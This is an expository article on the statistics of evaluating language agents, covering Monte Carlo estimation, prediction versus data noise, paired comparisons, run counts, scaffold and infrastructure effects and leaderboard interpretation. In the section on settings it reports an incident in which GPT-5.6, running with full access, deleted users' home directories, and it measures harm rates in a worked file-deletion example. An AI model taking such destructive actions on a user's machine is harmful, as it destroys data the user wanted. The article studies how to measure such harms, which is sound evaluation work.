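# Exact, Variance-Reduced and Sampled Evaluation of Language Agents

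## What is measured when an agent is evaluated

A language agent is a computer program in which a large language model carries out a task in steps. The model reads a text describing its situation and issues a command, the program executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Coding assistants work this way, as do programs that book flights or operate a web browser. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents by running them on set tasks and scoring what happens. Scores can measure capability, such as the share of software bugs an agent repairs, or safety, such as the share of runs in which it destroys a user's data.

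Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may have a success rate of 90% on one task and 50% on another, and may fail a task it passed the time before. A published score is therefore an estimate of an underlying average, with an error due to chance. Testers can shrink the error by running the agent more often. In some settings they can also compute the average exactly, or estimate it from fewer runs. All of these methods require a definition of the average, and the usual one comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to choose actions over time.

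### Environments and policies

An agent acts in an environment. The environment's state s is everything that affects what can happen next, such as the files on a disk or the records in a database. The agent takes an action a, such as a shell command or a click, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). If the next state depends only on the current state and the action, the environment and its scoring rule together form a Markov decision process. The simplest case is a finite environment, which has a finite list of states and actions and whose transition probabilities are all known.

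The agent's policy π is the rule it uses to choose its next action, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. The randomness comes from the language model, which Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) define in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* as a random function that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible outputs, from which the response is sampled.

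Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a full disk by deleting unneeded files. The agent can inspect the files, delete the ones it has picked, or stop. It acts in two states, Start (before any inspection) and Checked (after one). A deletion either succeeds or does harm by destroying something the user wanted, and either result ends the run. The table describes two policies, using invented numbers.

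| State | Action | Policy A | Policy B | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | inspect | 0.90 | 0.92 | Checked |
| Start | delete | 0.05 | 0.03 | success 0.6, harm 0.4 |
| Start | stop | 0.05 | 0.05 | the run ends with neither |
| Checked | delete | 0.80 | 0.80 | success 0.99, harm 0.01 |
| Checked | inspect again | 0.15 | 0.15 | Checked |
| Checked | stop | 0.05 | 0.05 | the run ends with neither |

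Both policies are memoryless, so their choices depend only on the current state. They behave identically once they have inspected the files. At Start, policy A deletes without looking 5% of the time and policy B 3% of the time.

Few real tasks are this simple. An agent at work on a computer does not see the state of the machine. It sees an observation o, such as the output of its last command, and has no direct view of, say, a file that another program is about to need. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, and it is the usual case for language agents. Since one observation may leave out something that an earlier one contained, the agent's choice depends on its history h, the sequence of observations and actions so far:

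hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The policy then becomes π(a | h). *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the notation with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The observation is the current web page and the instruction, the action is a line of text that runs a search or clicks a button, and the environment returns the next page.

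In principle, one can recover a Markov decision process by treating the whole history as the state. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) calls this combination of current observation and past interaction the "decision state". The difficulty is that there are then too many states. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the environments that researchers build for agents, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that a language agent's actions consist mainly of free text, whereas reinforcement learning traditionally dealt with a small set of actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), there are 10⁵⁰ possible replies of ten tokens, which is finite but far too many to list.

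### Rollouts, returns and values

A rollout, written τ, is one complete run of the agent from start to finish. Here is one from the disk example. The agent begins at Start and inspects the files. Now in Checked, it inspects them a second time, then deletes, and the deletion succeeds. Under policy A this rollout has probability

0.90 × 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.107.

The first three factors are the probabilities of the policy's choices, and the last is the probability of the environment's response. Inspecting always leads to Checked, so each of those transitions contributes a factor of 1. Under policy B, the first factor is 0.92 and the product is 0.109.

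The return R(τ) is the score of the rollout. In general it is the sum of rewards collected along the way, and researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1 so that they count for less. Many agent evaluations use a single undiscounted reward at the end, which is 1 if a specified event occurred and 0 if it did not. The reward should depend on the state of the world at the end of the run, not on the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the disk example, two returns are of interest. The first is 1 when the deletion succeeds, and the second is 1 when it does harm. The rollout above scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

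The value of a policy is its expected return:

J(π) = E[R(τ)]

E is the average over all possible rollouts, each weighted by its probability. When the return is either 0 or 1, the value is the probability that it is 1. The same definition covers a benchmark with many tasks if the starting state includes the task, because the average is then over tasks as well as the agent's random choices.

A policy has a separate value for each way of scoring it. Policy A does harm with probability 2.85% and succeeds with probability 86.9%, while policy B does harm with probability 2.07% and succeeds with probability 87.5%. The remaining runs, roughly one in ten, end because the agent stops. These probabilities come from solving a few small equations based on the table, without running either policy. Policy B is better on both measures, and its harm rate is about a quarter lower.

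The value describes a single run, but some users care about a series of runs. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per run succeeds in all of three runs only about 42% of the time. Even for these users, the success rate of a single run is the first quantity to determine.

### What a hundred rollouts would reveal

The standard way to estimate a value is Monte Carlo evaluation, which means running the agent n times independently and averaging the scores. The tester doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or have access to the model's internals, which is why nearly every published agent score comes from some form of this method.

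Such an estimate can have two kinds of error, bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole evaluation. Variance measures how much the results of those repetitions would scatter. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth due to sampling alone. Plain Monte Carlo evaluation has no bias if the runs take place under the conditions of interest. For a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its standard error over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many runs.

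Running a benchmark more times does not reduce bias. In the experiments behind Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the testers ran the same open models through different hosting companies. After a technical error, they retried the question up to three times and marked it wrong if the errors persisted. For a host with frequent errors, this lowers the score below what the model would achieve on a working connection, by the same amount on average whether the benchmark runs once or a thousand times. Epoch AI deliberately chose this rule to compare the hosts, but it would be biased as a measurement of the models.

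In 100 rollouts of each disk-clearing policy, policy A does harm in 2.85 runs on average and policy B in 2.07. The standard errors of the estimated harm rates are 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points, while the true rates are only 0.8 points apart. The number of harmful runs follows a binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each result. Policy A produces more harmful runs than policy B, which is the correct order, in 54.8% of such experiments. The two tie in 17.6%, and in the other 27.5% policy B looks more dangerous even though it is safer. Policy A has a 5.6% chance of completing all 100 runs without doing any harm, and policy B has a 12.4% chance.

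OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the GPT-5.6 models, includes a test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting data and user changes that the testers have planted in its way. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on avoidance and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. On a stricter measure, which also requires a correct solution, both scored 0.44. The card gives no error bars or run counts for these scores. If each avoidance score came from 100 independent pass-or-fail runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, as large as the difference. With several thousand runs per score, it would be below one point, and the decline would almost certainly be real.

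Several alternatives to Monte Carlo evaluation compute or estimate the same J(π). In a finite environment, one can solve a system of linear equations for the value without any rollouts. Importance sampling reuses rollouts of one policy to evaluate another, giving more weight to those the second policy was more likely to produce. The rollout described above, taken from policy A, would have a weight of 0.92/0.90 ≈ 1.02 in an estimate for policy B. A control variate is a quantity with a known average that reflects some of the luck in a run. Subtracting it from the score and adding back its average reduces variance without adding bias. Doubly robust estimators combine a model that predicts the score with importance sampling weights, and with enough data they converge to the true value if either the model or the weights are correct.

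### The model, its scaffold and its settings

Leaderboards usually attach a score to the name of a model, but the policy that earned the score also includes a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that assembles the prompt, offers tools, executes commands and determines when to retry or stop. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M, and leave the environment and the criteria for success outside it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also divides the policy into a model and a scaffold, and counts the tools as part of the environment. The boundary between policy and environment is partly a convention. A workable rule is that the selection of tools on offer belongs to the policy, and whatever a tool does after the agent calls it belongs to the environment.

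The scaffold, the software around the model, can affect an agent's score as much as the model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Six leading models on the standardised scaffold scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Changing the scaffold thus moved one model's score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point range across the six models. On the related SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI puts the effect of the scaffold at up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

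Small experiments of this sort need some caution, because chance also moves scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds each on 15 customer-service tasks, and changing the scaffold shifted a model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But one configuration, run twice with nothing changed, solved 11 tasks the first time and 13 the second, even though the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, was set to zero. Some of the four-task shift could well come from the same noise.

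The reliability of a ranking also depends on what is being ranked. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks using a coefficient that gives the share of variation in scores due to lasting differences between the things ranked. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, which are the complete systems that J(π) describes. For the underlying models, compared across scaffolds, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which complete system to buy but a poor guide to which model is better in general.

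Settings are also part of that system, and in safety evaluations they can determine whether a mistake does any damage. In July 2026 users complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported "a handful" of known cases. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that most of them involved full-access mode without a sandbox, a barrier that confines an agent's commands to a limited part of the machine. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and had deleted the home directory by mistake. The same command could have been harmless inside a sandbox, so the model's harm rate depends on whether it runs in one.

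The prompt has a similar effect. OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions not to overwrite data, and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. It is unclear from the system card whether GPT-5.5 had those instructions when it scored 0.88. If so, the comparison with GPT-5.6's 0.83 is between a model with a warning in its prompt and one without.

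## The kinds and size of sampling noise

Both disk-clearing policies had only one task, so all the chance in their results came from the agent's own random choices. A benchmark adds a second source of chance because it contains only a few hundred of the many tasks its makers could have chosen, and a different selection would have produced a different score. Testers need to distinguish the two sources because rerunning an agent on the same tasks doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks.

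### Prediction noise and data noise

Prediction noise is variation in a score caused by the agent behaving differently on the same task from run to run. Data noise is variation caused by which tasks from the population the benchmark includes.

Two agents that both score 50% on average can have different kinds of noise. Agent X has a 50% chance of solving any task, so its score has only prediction noise. Agent Y always solves half of the tasks in the population and never solves the other half, so its score has only data noise. On a fixed benchmark of 100 tasks, X's score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from run to run, while Y's score never changes. If the tester draws 100 new tasks for every run, both scores have a standard deviation of 5 points.

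Real agents have some of each, and the law of total variance says how the two add up. Let pᵢ be the agent's probability of success on task i, and p̄ the average of these probabilities over the population of tasks. For a score of 1 or 0,

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The left side is the total variance of one attempt at one randomly chosen task. Var(pᵢ) is the data variance, which is large when some tasks are much harder than others. The last term is the prediction variance, which is large when the agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others at many of the same tasks. The total depends only on the average score, so two agents with the same score have the same total variance, even if it is split differently between the two terms.

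Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this decomposition to language models. If the agent attempts each of n tasks K times, the standard error of its average score is

SE = √[(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n]

With one attempt per task, this reduces to √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n), the formula for n independent rollouts. More attempts per task reduce only the prediction variance. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds.

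It is easy to go wrong here by counting every attempt as a new task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran several models 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. GPT-5 with web search averaged 77.3%. Treating its 3,200 answers as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points. The published interval, which uses the average score on each question, is ±8.5 points. (One formula in the paper does pool the answers, but the published intervals do not follow it.)

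Related tasks cause a similar problem. In DROP, a reading test, several questions concern the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34. Programming benchmarks can have the same problem when many tasks come from one software project.

Data noise does not matter for every purpose. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where the aim is to answer exactly those questions. But a company choosing a coding agent cares about bugs that nobody has reported yet, so it needs an error bar that includes both kinds of noise.

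### Comparing two agents

If two agents attempt different tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Usually they attempt the same tasks and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison makes use of this by taking the difference dᵢ between the two scores on each task and measuring how much it varies:

SE_paired = √(Var(dᵢ)/n) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B)

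Here ρ is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks. If the agents have equal standard errors and ρ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example with this correlation mistakenly gives the saving as a third. Correcting the arithmetic lowers the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference from 969 to 727. Pairing requires the results for each task but no extra runs. It removes the part of the data noise that the agents share, much as a control variate removes luck of known size. It does not reduce the prediction noise, because the agents' random choices are independent.

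Testers can also work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. They choose a significance level, which is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size δ. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. The number of tasks required is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on one task. The z values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, so the squared sum is 7.85. In Miller's version V has three parts:

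V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

The first part, ω², is the data variance of the difference. The agents' prediction variances are σ_A² and σ_B², and their numbers of attempts per task are K_A and K_B.

The disk-clearing policies do harm in 2.85% and 2.07% of runs. There is only one task, so ω² is zero and n is the number of rollouts instead of tasks. V is the sum of the two policies' variances, 0.0277 + 0.0202 = 0.0479, and δ is 0.0078. The formula gives about 6,160 rollouts of each policy (using unrounded rates), or more than 12,000 in all. Pairing cannot reduce this number, because rollouts of the two policies on the same task share no noise that it could remove.

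Telling the policies' success rates of 86.9% and 87.5% apart would take even more rollouts, about 39,800 of each policy, because the gap is slightly smaller and scores near the middle of the scale vary more. If both harm rates were ten times lower, with policy B still about a quarter safer, comparing them would take about 63,000 rollouts of each. Monte Carlo evaluation therefore needs many rollouts to compare rare harms, even when one agent is much safer than another in relative terms.

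### Ten runs on the same 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest direct measurement of prediction noise in agents. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, where automated tests determine whether the agent's change to the code works. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training in programming) and the larger Devstral-2. Each ran in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers recommend. Ten runs of each of these twelve configurations on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories, the paper's term for the records of rollouts.

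Across ten runs with identical settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, with single runs between 21.4% and 26.4%. The standard deviation is a better measure than this range, which grows as runs are added. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Bjarnason and colleagues used these figures to calculate how many complete benchmark runs per agent are needed to detect a given improvement with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

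| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most papers on agents report one run. At the median standard deviation, one run of each agent is enough to detect a difference of 10 points but not 5. The table covers only prediction noise, so it applies only to comparing agents on these 500 tasks. Conclusions about other, similar tasks must also account for data noise.

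#### Nondeterminism at temperature zero

Runs at temperature zero can differ even though the model always chooses the most probable token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. That order depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses.

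Setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of them, though ten runs are too few to establish that the increase is real. The setting did alter some agents. DeepSWE-preview's score in R2E-Gym fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, while Devstral-2's score in nano-agent hardly changed, at 63.5% and 63.8%. Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore change the policy being tested without reducing the noise.

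Miller had advised against the practice on theoretical grounds. On a set of true-or-false questions, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The prediction noise disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

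#### How small differences grow

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In both cases, the runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. Each token depends on all the text before it, so an early difference in wording can lead to different commands and then to different results.

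In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a component of the web framework Django. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens. The agent then planned to search for the relevant class in one run and to check the source code in the other. Its first command searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The agent that looked only at the single file put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the wider search led to a correct solution.

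According to the paper, longer tasks should amplify such differences. This seems plausible for the course of a run, but the effect on the score cannot grow without limit, because the total variance of a pass-or-fail result never exceeds p̄(1 − p̄). Prediction noise could still account for a larger share of that variance on longer tasks.

#### Separating the two kinds of noise

DeepSWE-preview's results in R2E-Gym, which average 34.4%, allow a rough separation of prediction noise from data noise. The total standard error of a single run on 500 tasks is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.12 points. The prediction noise, which is the standard deviation between runs, was 1.5 points. Variances add, so the data noise is √(2.12² − 1.5²), also about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs lowers the total standard error from 2.12 to about 1.6 points, and no number of further runs would lower it below about 1.5.

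This division varies between agents. Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which leaves about 1.9 points of data noise. Each standard deviation is estimated from ten runs and could easily be off by a quarter.

The same ten runs yield two further measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks:

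pass@k = E[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]  pass^k = E[pᵢᵏ]

Pass@k matters to a user who can check solutions and discard the bad ones, while pass^k matters to a user who needs the agent to work every time. The 34.4% agent had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, these figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. If it had solved each task either always or never, both would have been 34.4%. The measured values fall between these extremes, as expected for an agent with both kinds of noise. Across the twelve configurations, the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero.

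The prediction variance is the average of pᵢ − pᵢ², which equals pass@1 minus pass^2. Readers can therefore calculate an agent's prediction noise from any report that gives both numbers.

### Which noise is larger

For a single agent, data noise and prediction noise are often of similar size. When two agents are compared on the same tasks, pairing cancels some of the data noise, so prediction noise makes up a larger share of the total. Wang measured both kinds of noise for every pair of models across many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all, and found that the paired prediction noise was usually larger than the paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 sampled answers per model and problem, the paired data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise.

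Wang also found that the total noise is easy to predict. For most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference between two models with similar scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

A simple model of task difficulty accounts for this. It assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters p̄ and 1 − p̄, which puts most tasks near 0 or 1. Each agent's total variance then divides equally into data variance and prediction variance, as it did for the 34.4% agent. If exactly the same tasks are hard for two agents, the data variance cancels in the comparison and their prediction variances add up to one agent's total. For two such agents that each score about 34% on SWE-bench Verified in a single run, the standard error of the difference in scores would be about 2.1 points with pairing and 3.0 without.

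Prediction noise dominates these comparisons, so averaging repeated runs can make them considerably more precise. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang calculates that the scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

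The gain is greatest for closely related models. Wang analysed two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified during training. The paired data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise, so averaging 36 predictions per task would cut the total noise to about a quarter of its single-prediction level.

This case also shows the effect of data noise, which the table of required runs leaves out. Suppose two related agents differ by 1 point and each has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. After 36 runs of each, the prediction noise in the difference is 0.35 points, which gives the intended 80% power. If the data noise in the difference is a sixth of its single-run prediction noise, it is also 0.35 points, and the two combine in quadrature to 0.50 points. The power for a conclusion that extends to similar tasks is then only about 52%.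 It would probably be lower with less closely related agents.

Wang's results come from tests of correctness, and it is not known whether the same pattern holds for safety tests. Even some correctness tests are exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while total noise was similar at both. On multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, total noise was higher than the rule predicts.

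With only a few runs per task, the data noise is easy to overestimate. An average of five attempts still contains prediction noise, which makes tasks look more different from each other than they are. On MATH500, estimates of the paired data variance that ignored this had a typical error of 70%, and adding more questions did not help. Subtracting an estimate of the leftover prediction variance corrects the problem.

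A more basic objection is that the average over attempts may be the wrong quantity to measure. Wang describes a model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another with a 90% chance. If both answer each question many times and submit their most frequent answer, both approach 100% accuracy, and the 30-point gap in expected score disappears. This matters for problems with short answers that can be counted, and less for an agent whose first attempt has already changed a user's files.

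#### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that testers report an intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the data variance divided by the total variance of a single attempt. For the 34.4% agent it is about 0.5. This coefficient describes how one agent's results vary over tasks, whereas the reliability coefficient of Hardy and colleagues compares agents with one another.

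On FRAMES, the coefficient ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test for general assistants, two models were run with web search: GPT-4o scored 6.6% and had a coefficient of 0.30, while GPT-5 scored 44.2% and had a coefficient of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues take the higher coefficient as evidence that GPT-5 is more consistent. They advise developers replacing a system component to trust a gain in accuracy only if the coefficient also improves.

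That advice relies too heavily on a ratio. By the paper's own figures, the average run-to-run variance on a GAIA question more than doubled, from about 0.04 for GPT-4o to about 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results varied less because it failed nearly every question. The coefficient still rose because the variance between questions grew even more. Conversely, an agent that solved every task with probability 0.95 would have a coefficient of zero, although most users would call it dependable.

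The study is more useful on how to divide a fixed number of rollouts among tasks. Its formula implies that testers should cover as many tasks as possible before repeating any, because a new task reduces both kinds of noise. If the data variance is five times the prediction variance, 400 rollouts spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 rollouts on 10 tasks. Repetition becomes worthwhile once testers have used every task in the benchmark, which is the usual situation for those who did not build it.

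### When the samples themselves are small

The formulas for confidence intervals and power assume that an average score follows a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that this assumption works for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but usually produces error bars that are much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred. They recommend Bayesian intervals and other methods designed for small samples. Wang, by contrast, considers more than 100 questions enough.

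The number of independent results needed for a reasonable normal approximation depends partly on the score. A hundred are enough at 50%, but not for rare harms. Policy B in the disk example completes 100 rollouts without doing harm 12.4% of the time. When that happens, the estimated standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, intervals calculated this way would contain policy B's true harm rate only about 87% of the time. An exact binomial calculation instead shows that 100 harmless rollouts are still compatible, at the 5% level, with a harm rate of nearly 3%.

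The same caution applies to measurements of the noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 258 tasks in which an agent must read images and operate simulated phone applications. One language model plays the user and another judges the result, so chance can enter in more places than in a test of code. Even so, the standard deviation over three complete runs was only 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge scored the same recorded rollouts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79.

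Three runs give only a rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 1.21 from three runs is compatible with a true value between about 0.6 and 7.6. For example, Kimi 2.6's scores varied less across complete runs than they did from the judge alone, which should not happen because complete runs include the judge's variation. Both agents scored 41.5% in the main test. At that score, one run on 258 tasks has a total standard error of about 3.1 points, and if the prediction noise is as low as it appears, nearly all of that error comes from the choice of tasks. Ma and colleagues compare the gaps between groups of models only with the smaller standard deviations.

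### Differences that more runs do not remove

Rerunning one judge does not show how much scores would change with a different judge. Ma and colleagues had three models score the same rollouts of Claude 4.5 Opus. Its success rate was 48.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5. The order of the agents stayed nearly the same across judges, but the scores moved by up to 12.4 points (for Qwen 3.5-27B), more than ten times the standard deviation from rerunning one judge.

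The computers an agent works on can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest killed a task's container, the isolated environment in which the agent was working, as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount. The most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

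As the resource limits rose to three times the recommended level, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change by more than noise could explain. Most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended level, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory, which made the benchmark easier.

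On one statistical task, some models start by installing many data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models implement the mathematics themselves and are unaffected. Changing the limit can therefore favour one model over another, as well as raise or lower all scores.

Anthropic calls this infrastructure noise, but it is not sampling noise. The agent has a different value J(π) under each regime, so a score from one regime is a biased estimate of performance under another. The error bars from Miller's formulas do not include this bias.

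The effect of memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten runs of each, five times the usual memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no significance level for this result. If the agent's prediction variance was similar to that of the 34.4% agent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point. The evidence for an effect on SWE-bench is therefore fairly weak, though scores did rise with each increase in memory.

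Some conditions can cause either bias or noise, depending on when the runs take place. Anthropic's staff noticed, without measuring it formally, that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when it is busy. Ten runs on one busy afternoon may therefore agree closely with each other and all be too low. Spreading the runs over different times and days turns this shared error into ordinary noise, which averaging reduces.

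For set-ups that stay fixed, the only remedy is to match or report them. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until the configurations are known to match. It also recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a separate, higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench's developers used this method to set the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. They had already changed 28 tasks for version 2.1. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that success rates rose most on tasks where the earlier failures came from unsuitable resources, faulty instructions or external software that had changed since the task was written. The same agent's scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 can therefore differ even without sampling noise.

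## When a reported difference is larger than the noise

Agent A's higher score on a leaderboard shows that it is better than agent B only if several further premises hold, and only some of these involve sampling noise. Many readers nevertheless take leaderboard order as a ranking of quality. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, arranged the premises into a procedure for comparing two agents from published results.

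### From a higher score to a better agent

Two submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 79.2% and 78.8% of its 500 tasks, a difference of two tasks. Any conclusion from comparing them applies to the complete systems, and a change of settings alone can greatly affect a system's score. On the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four test modes.

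The comparison also needs a stated population of tasks. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software projects in unequal numbers, and the usual score counts every task equally. A user who cares equally about all 12 projects would average the projects' success rates instead. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus scores 79.2% by the usual method and 76.8% by this one, while TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code scores 78.8% and 78.0%, so their order reverses. Both orders are correct, but they apply to different weightings of the tasks.

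Huang also calculates how far the mix of tasks would have to shift before a lead disappears. Suppose A leads by 10 points on tasks that make up 60% of a benchmark and trails by 10 points on the other 40%. Its overall lead is 2 points, which disappears if the split shifts from 60/40 to 50/50.

Sometimes the available data are not enough to compare agents. AgentRewardBench is a collection of web-agent runs that human experts have labelled as successes or failures. One of its four agents, based on Llama 3.3, has no runs on the tasks that involve images, so ranking all four on a population that includes such tasks requires guessing how the Llama agent would have done.

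Both scores must come from the same kind of label, and the label must measure what the reader cares about. On AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranks first under labels from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The judge accepted 18% of the runs that the experts had marked as failures, and an automatic checker rejected 42% of the runs that the experts had marked as successes.

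An interval for the difference describes what would happen if the tester repeated the evaluation, so the tester has to decide what would vary. The bootstrap, a common method, draws a new set of tasks at random from the actual ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this hundreds or thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw should take a whole task with all its attempts, or a whole cluster of related tasks.

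If the interval excludes zero, the direction of the difference is fairly certain, but the difference may still be too small to matter. Huang requires an estimated gap of at least 2 percentage points unless the user has a better rule, such as one based on the cost of switching agents. This margin applies only to the estimate, so a pair can pass with an estimated gap of 3 points and an interval from 0.5 to 5.5, even though the true gap could be well below 2. A buyer who needs a gain of 2 points should want the whole interval above 2.

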